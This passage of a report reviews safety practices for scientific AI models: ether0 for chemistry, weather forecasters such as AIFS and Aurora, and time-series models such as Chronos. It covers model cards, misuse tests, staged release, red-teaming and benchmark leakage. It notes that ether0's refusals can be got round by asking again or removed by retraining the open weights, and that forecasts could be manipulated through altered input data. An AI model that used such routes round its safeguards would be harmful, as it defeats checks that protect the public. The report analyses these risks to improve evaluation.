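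The figures of 983 in 1,000 and 11 per cent seem to conflict, but they fit together if the testers ran each prompt many times. Suppose every attempt had the same 11 per cent chance of a refusal. After 35 attempts, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.11)^{35}\approx 0.98$$

ether0 refused almost every prompt at least once when asked repeatedly, which suggests that the refusals depended more on chance than on content. If a few suspicious-looking prompts had triggered them, the refusals would have been concentrated on those prompts. A chemist whose molecule-design request is refused can ask again, and presumably so can someone with worse intentions, although *MolRGen* didn't measure how often ether0 refuses dangerous requests. ether0's developers consider safeguards for such models necessary and want better ones.

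Two features of ether0 make it harder for the model to refuse the right requests. Narayanan and colleagues report that their intensive training removed the original model's ability to hold a multi-turn conversation, so ether0 cannot ask what a molecule is for and consider the answer. Many of the questions it answers also consist mainly of a chemical structure and a property to change, which, like a DNA sequence, reveal little about the user's purpose.

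### FutureHouse's case for release

FutureHouse also explained in its model card, in an edit by the user whitead, why it thought ether0 was safe to release. It reasoned that the structures of toxic and narcotic compounds are generally known, so the model's ability to adjust toxicity was not a significant risk. It also said that ether0 gives no more help with "tacit knowledge" tasks, such as purifying a substance or producing it in larger amounts, than a web search or a language model of similar size.

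FutureHouse offered more than Meta did for UMA, and its argument resembles von Csefalvay's reply to the 2022 warning, that dangerous molecules are already known and finding them is not the hard part. But its reassurance that ether0 adds nothing to purification or large-scale production concerns skills it never set out to teach the model. Narayanan and colleagues report that ether0 did beat the leading general models of the time, and human chemists working without reference tools, at designing molecules. For that skill, the only argument is that existing poisons are already known, but a model that proposes new molecules is not limited to existing ones. The refusal training has the same limit, because it starts from the treaty's lists.

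FutureHouse could be right that the overall risk is small, but the card's safety section describes no test, so readers have to trust the comparison with a web search.

FutureHouse released the model on its own platform and as a download in the same announcement, rather than in stages. The weights have a permissive licence, and before the edit FutureHouse offered them "for any use" in the model card. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals with further training.

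| Practice | UMA | Meta's OMol25 models | ether0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Training data and one known bug; no misuse section | Shared page for data and models; no misuse section | Section on limits and a section on safety |
| Misuse evaluation | One general sentence in the research paper | None on the page | Reasons for judging the risk low; no test described |
| Staged or gated release | Identity form, excluded countries, use policy | Same for the models; data openly licensed | None: hosted version and weights together |
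| Red-teaming | None described | None described | None described |

ether0 supports the idea that text makes some practices easier to adopt, since it has refusal training and a safety section and Meta's models have neither. But Meta's models have the gate and the use policy, which don't depend on how a model communicates. None of the three has a published misuse evaluation, including the one that answers questions in English. One language model from one laboratory is thin evidence for a general rule.

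### Which chemistry models need a misuse evaluation?

Epoch AI's survey of biological models, which found few safeguards, also covered some models of small molecules, the usual ingredients of medicines. As in biology, many chemistry models probably need no special testing. Chemists often divide chemistry models into property predictors, which calculate properties of a known structure, and generators, which propose new structures. UMA is a predictor, Microsoft's MatterGen is a generator that proposes new crystals, and ether0 does both.

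The case for evaluation is stronger for generators, such as the model in the 2022 warning, because they do the harder part of the work. Narayanan and colleagues, writing about science in general, note that measuring how well a molecule dissolves may be simple, while inventing one that dissolves as well as you want can be very difficult. A model that makes invention easier therefore saves everyone more work, including people who want something harmful.

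However, the division between models that predict and models that design is not a safe basis for exempting predictors. Narayanan and colleagues trained ether0 to make molecules more soluble by scoring its suggestions with an existing solubility predictor, which could not design anything itself. Google DeepMind's argument that AlphaFold only predicts structures has had the same problem since structure predictors became parts of design systems.

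A model's subject matter therefore affects its risk as much as whether it predicts or generates. A model that generates battery materials would be less useful to a poisoner than one that predicts effects on the human body. UMA falls between these two. It does not model the human body, and most of its uses are in catalysts, materials and crystals. But Wood and colleagues also tested it on how well drug molecules fit proteins, a step in designing medicines, and for one of those measurements its errors were close to those of the slower calculation it replaces. A short written assessment of plausible misuses, like the one Google DeepMind published for AlphaFold 3, would be a reasonable precaution for UMA.

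ether0 calls for an actual test, since it designs drug-like molecules, suggests reactions for making them and answers questions about toxicity. FutureHouse has already said what the comparison should be: a web search or a language model of similar size. The Mistral model that it started from would serve well as the second. Testers could give both models the same set of sensitive design and planning tasks, have chemists grade the answers in private, and publish only the difference in scores. They would need to test a version without the refusal training too, because that is what anyone with the weights can make.

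## What happened in weather models?

A weather model can contribute to serious harm even when everyone involved means well, because people act on its forecasts. *Adoption of Ethical Principles for Machine Learning in the Meteorological Domain* (Benn-Maksimovic, Schmidt and Mahendran, 2026) mentions farmers who harvest at the wrong time, airlines that face unexpected delays and emergency services that are unprepared for severe weather. Even an accurate forecast fails if people misunderstand it, or ignore it because they don't trust it.

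Storm Ciarán, which set low-pressure records for England in 2023, showed how hard the worst weather events are to predict. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Aurora*, the storm's intensity surprised many people, and a later study found that even the most advanced AI models had difficulty predicting its rapid strengthening and peak winds.

Somebody could also manipulate a forecast for gain. Gas prices may rise when traders expect a cold winter, so a trader who could make a forecast colder might profit. *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026) adds that forecasts and climate projections affect insurance costs, property prices and farming, and that some people may want to sway public opinion about the climate.

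Someone attacking a weather model wants its forecasts to be wrong, whereas the misuse feared in biology and chemistry requires a model that works well. A misuse evaluation would not detect a model's vulnerability to such an attack, but red-teamers could look for it.

### How forecasters check a model

Meteorologists guard against bad forecasts mainly through forecast verification, which means systematically comparing forecasts with what happened. They developed it over decades for physics-based models, which calculate the weather from equations for how air, heat and water move. Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues describe comparing forecasts with observations from weather stations, satellites and radar, and doing case studies of hurricanes and other extreme weather. Developers of AI models use similar measures and also compare their models' forecasts with those of the best physics-based models.

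People who test weather models have an advantage over those who evaluate biology models for misuse, because they learn within days whether a forecast was right. They still need several measures, since a model can do well on one for the wrong reason. Many AI weather models are trained to minimise mean squared error, which counts a misplaced storm as two errors, one where the model put it and one where it really was.

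Suppose 20 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring towns, with an equal chance for each. A model that picks one town has no error half the time. The other half, it is wrong about both towns and its squared errors add up to $20^2+20^2=800$, so its average is 400. A model that forecasts 10 millimetres for both towns always scores $10^2+10^2=200$. The second model scores better, even though its forecast cannot come true and it never predicts heavy rain.

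Testers can detect this blurring with the frequency bias index:

$$\mathrm{FBI}=\frac{\text{number of times the model forecast the event}}{\text{number of times the event happened}}$$

An index above 1 means the model forecasts the event too often, and an index below 1 means it does so too rarely. A model can score exactly 1 and still forecast the event for the wrong days, so testers combine the index with other scores.

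Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues point out that weather stations are unevenly spread and that parts of Africa lack observations. A model may learn less about such places, and its forecasts there are harder to verify.

### How AIFS became operational

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation with 35 member and co-operating states, runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), a leading physics-based model. It has also built an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which has a Transformer between two graph networks. Like Aurora, AIFS predicts the weather six hours ahead and uses that output as the next input.

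*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that ECMWF ran a test version of the model four times a day from October 2023 and published its forecasts. The team compared that version's 2023 forecasts with measurements from European weather stations and found that it predicted less than a millimetre of rain too often and more than 10 millimetres too rarely. It also sometimes predicted negative rainfall, and sometimes more convective rain (from showers and thunderstorms) than total rain.

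The team corrected the impossible values by adding a final layer to the network. For total rain, the layer replaces any negative number with zero. For convective rain, it computes

$$cp=\mathrm{HardTanh}(cp')\times tp$$

where $tp$ is the total rain and $cp'$ is the network's raw output for convective rain. HardTanh turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, so convective rain becomes a fraction of the total and can never exceed it. Moldovan and colleagues used this layer during training as well as in the finished model, and found that it improved the rain forecasts and largely removed the excess drizzle.

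On 25 February 2025, ECMWF began running its AI forecasting model, AIFS, operationally "side by side" with its physics-based model, the IFS (ECMWF, 2025). It reported that AIFS beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. The IFS kept one clear advantage, a finer grid spacing of 9 kilometres compared with about 28 for AIFS.

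Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, also report that AIFS accurately forecast the January 2025 snowfall on the American Gulf Coast four days ahead. Such snowfall is expected there about once a century, and the model's training data contained no clear parallel. Pinnington and colleagues take the forecast as a sign that the model had learnt some atmospheric physics and was not merely repeating the past. The result is encouraging, but a single success chosen afterwards cannot show how often the model would miss such an event.

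### The rain that never fell

AIFS initially performed well, but then began to forecast rain in places far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) calls the fault "Rain Pox" because of the spots it left on rainfall maps. *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, published by ECMWF, reports that the spots always seemed to appear in the same places, including the Fens of eastern England and southern Mongolia. The false rain usually came to 1 or 2 millimetres a day, but could reach 25.

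ECMWF traced the fault to soil moisture. Training had given this variable too much weight, and AIFS had learnt a link between wet soil and rain that does not exist in nature. The problem became visible when ECMWF introduced a new version of the IFS, which changed the soil-moisture values that AIFS starts from. ECMWF retrained the model with a hundredth of the original weight on soil moisture and replaced the faulty version in summer 2025.

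The long public trial could not have revealed this fault because the test version did not use soil moisture, which Moldovan and colleagues added for the operational version. The sixteen months of experience with AIFS therefore came partly from a different model. Language-model developers face the same problem when they update a system after testing it.

Average scores did little to reveal the fault either. ECMWF reports in the *AIFS Single* model card that skill did not change significantly between the faulty version and the corrected one. Errors at a few points hardly affect a global average, but they matter to a local farmer deciding whether to harvest.

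The AIFS model card on Hugging Face describes the training data and procedure, and compares the model's forecasts with observations from weather balloons and ground stations and with the IFS. It gives separate results for Europe, the tropics and the middle and high latitudes of each hemisphere, much as Mitchell and colleagues recommended. According to the card, AIFS makes tropical cyclones too weak.

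The card links to the list of known faults, which ECMWF keeps updated. According to the list, AIFS underestimates the strongest winds around cyclones, sometimes predicts rain without cloud, and still predicts small amounts of rain over the Sahara. ECMWF is also investigating persistent errors in sunlight forecasts around the Horn of Africa. A separate list, ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues*, covers the ensemble version, which makes 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather. Beyond ten days, that version can produce false patterns under high mountains.

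Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for hidden code that could run on a user's computer. A user, geochrys, pointed out in *Unsafe Flagged Checkpoints* that the scan had flagged the files of a later AIFS version as unsafe, and asked for a safer file format. The scan does not check forecast quality, but it is a rare case of a safety measure that reached a weather model automatically through its hosting platform, without ECMWF having to design it.

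### Is parallel running a form of staged release?

ECMWF let anyone see the AIFS forecasts from October 2023 and later download the weights, whereas OpenAI limited access to GPT-2. People were meant to rely on AIFS more at each stage of its development. It began as an experiment that member states and users helped to refine, and became a supported service while the older system kept running beside it.

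Running AIFS alongside the IFS serves the same purpose as staged release. Unlike GPT-2's release, it also gives forecasters a second system to use if AIFS fails and to compare with AIFS while both are running. A large disagreement between the two is a reason to look more closely at the forecasts.

This protection is incomplete. AIFS starts from the same estimate of the atmosphere's current state as the IFS, so an error in that estimate affects both. Someone who downloads AIFS may never look at the IFS forecast, and ECMWF cannot replace a faulty version on that person's computer.

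ECMWF tested the next major AIFS upgrade with the new version of the IFS before making either operational. The first ensemble version of AIFS performed worse when it started from experimental data produced by the new IFS, so ECMWF upgraded both systems on the same day, 12 May 2026. Test data from the new IFS became available in February, which gave users almost three months to prepare, and ECMWF told every user to test the new data from both systems.

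The checklist's strong form of staged release requires that findings at one step can delay the next. ECMWF's 2026 upgrade comes close, since a test result determined when it replaced the model. The four leading biology developers reported nothing similar. But ECMWF's finding was about accuracy, and nobody was deciding whether the model was too dangerous to share.

### The Destination Earth guidelines

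ECMWF carries out part of Destination Earth, a European Union programme to build detailed digital models of the planet. Under this programme, staff at the technology company Atos and its subsidiary Eviden wrote a series of papers on the ethics of AI forecasting. The series includes the papers by Benn-Maksimovic and colleagues and by Mahendran and colleagues, as well as *Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), which is for developers.

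The EU paid for the work, and ECMWF staff reviewed at least two of the papers. All three papers carry a notice that the views are the authors' own and that ECMWF gives no warranty for the contents. The guidelines are therefore advice from consultants, and nobody is required to follow them, including the measures labelled mandatory.

Schmidt and colleagues adapted a general catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, and graded each measure as a "must", a "should" or a "could". These are the ones closest to the practices of language-model developers and to forecast verification:

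| Grade | Measures |
|---|---|
| Must | Compare forecasts with real-world data and physics-based models; use several metrics; document training and validation, for example with model cards; write release notes for new versions |
| Should | Define the intended uses; check that forecasts are physically plausible; test by region and subgroup; monitor incoming data for changes |
| Could | Carry out red-teaming; train the model to resist manipulated data |

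Schmidt and colleagues' guidelines require developers to document how they trained and validated a model, but a model card is only one suggested format. The guidelines recommend, but don't require, stating the model's intended use, which was one of the main things Mitchell and colleagues wanted a card to include. Schmidt and colleagues also mark which measures are specific to AI. These include documenting training, but not comparing the model with real-world data and physics-based models, because forecasters already made those comparisons. In effect, the guidelines add the kind of documentation used for language models to an established system of testing.

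The weather-model releases include no misuse evaluation or staged access. This is fairly proportionate to the risk, since a good forecast gives an attacker little that the public doesn't already have.

A change in the incoming data caused the Rain Pox fault, which produced physically absurd results. Monitoring incoming data and checking forecasts for plausibility are the two measures most likely to catch such a problem early, yet both are only recommended, which makes the grading look less convincing.

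Mahendran and colleagues describe red-teaming as something that "could" be done, both to test the computer systems around a model and to simulate attempts to deceive the model itself. They give some reasons for treating it as a low priority. They write that attacks on AI forecasts "have not been observed in operational systems" and would require great expertise and sustained effort. Weather centres also secure and check the data that their models receive.

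The absence of known attacks is only modestly reassuring, because AIFS had been operational for less than a year when Mahendran and colleagues finished their paper, and a manipulated forecast would work best if it looked like an ordinary mistake. Theoretical studies have shown that small changes to the input could hide or invent extreme weather. Mahendran and colleagues are more supportive of red-teaming than the guidelines are, and recommend it as one way to make AI forecasting more resilient. They also suggest voluntary codes of conduct, partly because the EU's AI Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting.

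Training a weather model to ignore small changes in its input would make it harder to manipulate but worse at forecasting, because a small difference in today's atmosphere can determine whether a storm forms next week. Image recognition doesn't have this problem, since a face is still the same face when a few pixels change. Mahendran and colleagues therefore think this kind of training may do more harm than good in weather models.

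### Microsoft's warnings about Aurora

Aurora's model card on Hugging Face contains almost nothing about risk, but Microsoft describes two main risks in the documentation it publishes with the code. Non-experts might use the model in ways Microsoft did not intend, and others might base consequential decisions on it without expert checks, for example in emergency response, critical infrastructure or planning to protect lives.

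Microsoft advises developers to have an expert review forecasts before anyone acts on them, to take starting data only from credible sources such as meteorological agencies, and to compare Aurora with physics-based models for the place and variable they care about. The advice on starting data is the closest the document comes to addressing manipulation. Microsoft also says that unusual or unlucky inputs can produce "arbitrarily poor predictions", and that forecasts may be less reliable for rare extremes.

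Microsoft's account of the hazard is more specific and better than the one Meta wrote for UMA, but it contains no sign of a misuse evaluation or red-teaming. Bodnar and colleagues tested Aurora on extreme heat and cold and on Storm Ciarán, so some evidence supports Microsoft's warning about extremes.

Microsoft's documentation for *Aurora* has become longer and less strict. With an earlier version, Microsoft stated that the code had not been developed or tested for non-academic purposes and "should not be used as such". The current text permits such use at the user's own risk. In late 2024, Microsoft offered the weights under terms that excluded commercial use, but by April 2026 it had switched to the permissive MIT licence. It has also added sections on intended use, out-of-scope use and responsible AI, which give users more information about the risks.

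Access to Aurora widened, but the documentation does not connect the change of licence to a safety finding. Commercial interest is at least as likely an explanation. Microsoft's *Aurora 1.5* describes a 2026 version with hourly forecasts and 22 more weather variables as an "enterprise-grade weather solution". The energy company BKW already uses it in its operations, alongside Microsoft's other weather models.

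Microsoft tested Aurora 1.5 extensively. The company reports that the ensemble version beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 88.9 per cent of the combinations of variable and forecast length that it tested. It also ran the new model on every tropical cyclone of 2024 and 2025, all of which came after the period covered by the model's final round of training. The error in the predicted track was about a third lower than with the original Aurora. Track error measures only a storm's position, and people in the storm's path also need to know how strong it will be, which AIFS tends to underestimate.

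The cautious documentation for Aurora's code is hard to reconcile with the confident announcement that came later. Microsoft still tells people who download the open model not to treat it as an operational weather service, while it offers operational support through its own managed products. It may well add checks in those products, and it says that AI models should complement physics-based ones. But its catalogue entry for *Aurora-1.5* is only a few short paragraphs long and marks the new version as a preview, and customers can't learn from it which of the older warnings still apply.

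### WeatherNext and FourCastNet 3

Google's WeatherNext is a family of global forecasting models. The company's *Use case and limitations for WeatherNext* recommends them for predicting severe events such as cyclones and extreme temperatures, and for providing inputs to other systems such as flood models. It says that running many forecasts to estimate uncertainty is vital for critical decisions, whereas Microsoft treats such decisions mainly as a reason for caution.

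Google openly describes its weather models' technical faults. WeatherNext Graph, which produces a single forecast, gives blurred results at longer range, and WeatherNext 2 can leave faint honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh. All the models learn to match an estimate of the atmosphere that may differ from ground measurements. They learnt about rain from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, so their rain forecasts also inherit its limits and biases.

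The last of these faults matters for flood forecasting, a use Google itself suggests, because a flood model that receives biased rainfall may give a poor warning. Google lists the use and the weakness in separate places and does not connect them. Its account covers only accuracy and does not discuss manipulation or other deliberate misuse.

The safety section of *Earth-2 FourCastNet 3*, NVIDIA's documentation for its global weather model, is much less specific to weather. It is a company-wide form with a short answer in each field. One field is for describing any "life critical impact", which is relevant to a weather model because a missed storm can kill people. NVIDIA answers that the model can forecast extreme weather and that users should understand its accuracy and limits, then refers them to the research paper.

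In the field for restrictions on use, NVIDIA writes "Abide by Apache 2.0 license." That licence sets conditions for copying and sharing software, such as keeping copyright notices, but doesn't forbid any use of the model, including using it to mislead a forecaster.

NVIDIA says on the form that it limits access to the dataset and to model development to people who need it. This is standard computer security, but it also makes it harder to tamper with a weather model's training data, and Schmidt and colleagues list the same restriction as a "must". A general form can therefore record a useful precaution even if nobody adapted the form to the model, although NVIDIA gives no details that an outsider could check.

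### Weather models on the checklist

The table adds forecast verification to the four practices on the checklist. It includes NVIDIA's safety form for FourCastNet 3 and Google's account of WeatherNext's uses and limits.

| Practice | AIFS | Aurora | WeatherNext | FourCastNet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or other risk documentation | Detailed card and updated lists of faults | Bare card; risks and limits described with the code | Uses and technical faults | Short answers on a company-wide form |
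| Misuse evaluation | None described | Risks named; no misuse test described | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Staged or gated release | Experiment first, then operation beside the IFS; open weights | Open weights, first non-commercial and then under the MIT licence | Larger ensembles available through Google's cloud service | Apache 2.0 licence |
| Red-teaming | None described | None described | Not discussed | Not discussed |
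| Forecast verification | Observations, the IFS and a rare snowstorm | Physics-based forecasts and past extremes | Refers to research on severe events | Refers to the research paper |

The gaps in misuse evaluation may be harmless, but the gaps in red-teaming are harder to dismiss. Verification can show that a model is accurate when given unmanipulated data, but manipulated data could still easily cause a model with excellent scores to produce wrong forecasts. Testers would have to run the model on manipulated data to find out.

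## What happened in time-series models?

Time-series models forecast whatever numbers their users supply, from hospital admissions to share prices, while weather models forecast only the atmosphere. Public agencies check weather models every day, but the user of a time-series model may be the only person who learns whether its forecast was right. Published time-series models include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai and Toto, from Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems.

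### Where a bad forecast could hurt people

Health services use forecasts of respiratory infections to plan for the worst weeks of winter. Ansari and colleagues compared Chronos-2's forecasts for 31 European countries with a combined forecast from many specialist teams. Chronos-2 was competitive one week ahead and better at longer range.

A hospital that relied on Chronos-2 would need its quantiles to be accurate. If the hospital opens enough beds to meet the 0.9 quantile of forecast demand, it expects to run short one day in ten. If the model's 0.9 quantile is really a 0.8 quantile, the hospital will run short one day in five, and no single forecast would reveal the error. In 23 of 24 tests, Chronos-2 was the best calibrated of the models that Ansari and colleagues compared, but that does not show that its quantiles are accurate enough for a hospital.

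Accuracy also varies by field. On river flow in 1,582 German catchments, Chronos-2 had a median score of 0.68 without fine-tuning, compared with 0.90 for a specialised system, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning closed the gap. A flood agency that used Chronos-2 without fine-tuning would therefore get less accurate forecasts than either alternative would provide.

Errors in electricity forecasts can leave a grid operator with too little power in reserve. In finance, *Multivariate Financial Forecasting using the Chronos Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) applied Chronos models to stocks and interest rates. If many investors relied on one model, they could make the same mistake at once.

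*Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026), written by the model's developers, acknowledges some of the general weaknesses. It reports that classical statistical methods still extrapolate simple patterns more cleanly and behave more predictably on unfamiliar data. According to the paper, the gap appears in extreme values and sudden changes of behaviour, which are common in epidemics and market crashes, when people most need a good forecast.

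### What the developers put on their cards

The model cards include very little of this. On the Chronos-2 card, Ansari and colleagues explain how to install the model, run it on Amazon's cloud service and cite the paper. They list the training data but have no section on intended use, limits or misuse. By August 2026, Hugging Face was counting about 37 million downloads of the model a month, although automated systems that fetch the files repeatedly can inflate such figures.

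Google Research's cards for TimesFM have become less informative about the model's limits. *TimesFM*, the card for version 1.0, states that the developers had not calibrated the model's quantiles after training and that the input must have no gaps. The card for version 2.5, *timesfm-2.5-200m-pytorch*, describes the checkpoint as "not an officially supported Google product" and refers users to BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, for official support.

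Google released TimesFM 3.0 on 31 August 2026, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026). Its model card, Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, describes the architecture and training data but lists no limitations. The licence forbids commercial use, which version 1.0's Apache 2.0 licence allowed. Google gives no reason for the change on the card, but a commercial motive seems more likely than a safety one, since the company offers TimesFM through BigQuery.

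Khwaja and colleagues compare Toto 2.0 to GPT-2 because larger versions of Toto now reliably perform better. Datadog released all five sizes, from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, together under the Apache 2.0 licence, whereas OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Their report discusses GPT-2 only as an example of scaling.

### A card that software began

Upload software generated most of Salesforce's card for Moirai-MoE, a 2024 mixture-of-experts version of Moirai. The card opens with an automatic notice that the model was uploaded to Hugging Face using that software. Below it are two fields, "Library" and "Docs", each filled with "[More Information Needed]".

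The placeholders were there in February 2025, and a June 2026 copy of the card for Salesforce's small version, *moirai-moe-1.0-R-small*, still has them. They remained even though staff edited the card by hand twice in November 2024, according to its edit history, which also shows an automatic upload of the model.

The rest of the card is a paragraph headed "Ethical Considerations". Salesforce says the release is for research only and that it has not evaluated the model for every purpose. It says users should check accuracy, safety and fairness, and take particular care where errors or misuse could affect people's lives or rights. The paragraph ends with links to the company's general and AI use policies.

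This advice is sensible, but it doesn't mention forecasting and would apply equally well to a chatbot. It also leaves testing to users without telling them where the model is weak. The software company PromptLayer treats this standard paragraph as a selling point. Its page on *moirai-moe-1.0-R-base* describes the model as "emphasizing ethical AI deployment and safety considerations", although Salesforce reports no safety test on the card.

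### How Hugging Face fills the gaps

Hugging Face's staff also improve other people's model cards. *Improve model card metadata and add prominent links to paper and code*, a request by nielsr of its community science team, proposed adding dataset labels, links and the authors' names to the card of one Toto 2.0 model. Datadog, which had uploaded the model with the same software used for Moirai-MoE, accepted the changes. *Add model card for TIC-FM*, also by nielsr, offered a card to the developers of a model that classifies time series, but the owner closed the request without merging it.

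TimesFM 1.0 received similar help when osanseviero changed a few lines of its model card in *Add some metadata*. Google accepted the change the same day. The page labels osanseviero as a member of Google's organisation, so the help may not have come from outside.

Following these requests makes models easier to find and cite, which benefits both Hugging Face and the developers. The requests don't include documenting a model's limits or risks. Hugging Face can supply links and labels from a published paper, but it can report safety tests only if someone has run them.

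### When the test is in the training data

The cards do address one problem with benchmark scores, which can be too high if a model trained on the test data. People choose between forecasting models largely by these scores. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets through 22 models and found that only 6 per cent had never appeared in any model's training. Lag-Llama's training data, for example, included Australian electricity demand, which the Chronos and TimesFM teams used to test their models on unfamiliar data.

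Leakage can also be indirect. A model trained on German share prices from 2020 has learned when the pandemic crash came, and can use that to "forecast" American prices. Meyer and colleagues trained a small Transformer on each of two nearly identical collections of 484 series. In one, seven stock indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020. Neither collection included the American S&P 500 index. Up to 1 May 2020, the model with the later data had an average error of about 190 points on the S&P 500, compared with 217 for the other. After that, they did equally well.

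Meyer and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment with two versions of Moirai, one of which had trained on 0.1 per cent of the test data. That version's average percentage error was 8 points lower on short forecasts and 29 points lower on long ones. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the two versions trained on different data collections. Twelve of the figures behind these averages also appear under two different datasets, which looks like a copying error.

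Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, measured the effect of contamination in released versions of Chronos. They used American rain gauges because the Chronos training data include some gauges but not their neighbours in the same network. They took about 300 stretches of 576 days from the included gauges and about 300 from the excluded ones, gave the model the first 512 days of each stretch and scored it on the last 64. They compared the stretches from the included gauges with the training files day by day and kept the 299 that matched exactly.

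Their measure was cross-entropy (CE), for which lower is better:

$$\Delta=\overline{\mathrm{CE}}_{\text{in training}}-\overline{\mathrm{CE}}_{\text{not in training}}$$

If having seen the data helped, $\Delta$ should be negative. For the version with 46 million parameters it was +5.03, so the model did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. Five models from other families, whose published training data do not list these gauges, also found them harder. The 95 per cent interval for $\Delta$ ran from −5.65 to 16.05, and the average for the other gauges was 134.65. The largest advantage consistent with the data was therefore

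$$\frac{5.65}{134.65}\approx 4.2\%$$

Yang and colleagues put the limit at 5.2 to 5.7 per cent across four sizes of Chronos, after adjusting for the difficulty of the gauges and for neighbouring gauges that record the same storms.

They then added copies of other rainfall records to a training set and continued training six models on it. The 46-million-parameter Chronos predicted exact copies noticeably better after 20 exposures, and TimesFM did so after about 10. Moirai showed no effect after 320 exposures. They estimate that Chronos's original training had only about a 1 in 550 chance of including any one tested stretch in exactly that form, which helps explain the small gap.

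The result is reassuring for Chronos and rainfall, but the study could reliably detect only a gap of 11.5 per cent or more. TimesFM also learned from near-copies and blends of the records, so the Chronos result cannot be assumed to hold for it. Yang and colleagues found a separate weakness in a standard accuracy score, which can keep a benchmark from distinguishing a good model from a poor one even without leakage. The score was identical for the smallest Chronos and each larger version on at least 97 per cent of stretches, because most days were dry and the models' central forecast was usually no rain.

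### Cleaner tests

Developers have commercial reasons to take leakage seriously, because their rivals do. Salesforce advertised that Moirai-MoE beat TimesFM and Chronos even though those two models had been trained on some of the test data. Salesforce later said that part of Moirai 2.0's training data came from "non-leaking subsets" of the Chronos data. Amazon and Google now state on their model cards that they excluded data overlapping with particular benchmarks.

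Datadog went further and pretrained Toto 2.0 only on synthetic series and measurements from its own computer systems, with no customer data. However, the company chose the mix of training data and other settings by their scores on validation data from GIFT-Eval, a popular benchmark. GIFT-Eval is therefore a less independent test of Toto than TIME, a newer benchmark on which Toto also came first.

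*It's TIME* (2026) introduced that benchmark, with 50 fresh datasets and 98 forecasting tasks. Fresh data become less useful for testing once developers train on them, so *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing each model only on data from after its knowledge cutoff. *Foundation or Formula?* instead uses simulated series generated for the experiment, though these may not resemble real data on illness or demand. Meyer and colleagues want test data that are new and that date from after the training data of every model compared.

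Leakage testing is the closest thing this field has to a safety evaluation. Outsiders describe a method, measure an effect and challenge developers' claims, and the results can stop a hospital or grid operator from trusting an inflated score. But even a score that isn't inflated does not show whether a model is accurate enough for a particular hospital.

### Is it reasonable to skip misuse tests?

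The table combines the cards with the developers' papers and announcements.

| Practice | Chronos-2 | TimesFM 2.5 and 3.0 | Moirai-MoE | Toto 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or other risk documentation | Use and training data; no limits | Technical details; no limits on the 3.0 card | Placeholders and a general ethics paragraph | Weaknesses discussed in the research report |
| Misuse evaluation | None described | None described | General warning; no test | None described |
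| Staged or gated release | Open weights | Open weights; 3.0 for non-commercial use | Open weights for non-commercial use | All five sizes released together |
| Red-teaming | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Leakage control | Excludes test data that overlap with GIFT-Eval | 3.0 excludes datasets that overlap with fev-bench | Rivals' leakage noted | No public data in pretraining |

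Developers have good reason to leave out the misuse evaluation. Time-series models, like weather models, have no separate harmful skill to measure, and anyone planning harm could already use free statistical software. Chronos-2 did about as well as standard statistical methods when Ansari and colleagues used it to forecast the prices of 110 groups of German consumer goods one at a time. It did better when it forecast related prices together, but that is a modest improvement in a skill many people already have. Restricting access would also inconvenience thousands of honest users for little benefit.

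This argument covers people who use a forecast to do harm, but not people who attack a forecast that others rely on. Anyone can download Chronos-2 and search for a small change in past data that produces a large change in the forecast. They could then try it on a company that uses the same model, if they can alter the company's data. Weather centres check their incoming data carefully, but a shop or a small utility may not. Chronos-2's popularity makes the attack more worthwhile, because the same change could work against many users.

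That is a reason for red-teaming, which would need only the open weights and some ordinary data, but not for the kind of misuse evaluation that biology models need. Accidents are still the more likely danger, and developers could reduce them using results they already have. For example, Amazon could put Chronos-2's river-flow scores on the model card, where a flood agency would see them before using the model.

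## Do laws require these practices outside language models?

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires Amazon to list Chronos-2's weaknesses on its model card, Meta to test UMA for misuse, or the Arc Institute to release a DNA model in stages. The EU has binding rules for AI models, but it wrote them with language, image and video generators in mind. The United States had a reporting rule that singled out biological models, but revoked it in January 2025 after 15 months.

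### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act puts duties on anyone who places a "general-purpose AI model" on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The Act defines this as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. Models still in research or prototyping don't count until they reach the market. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

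A developer can't easily tell from that definition whether a model qualifies, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a more concrete test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. That amount of compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training set. The Commission chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It considers that no other kind of output gives models such a wide range of abilities.

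A speech transcriber can meet both conditions and still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, while a model that doesn't meet them can count if it is unusually general. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

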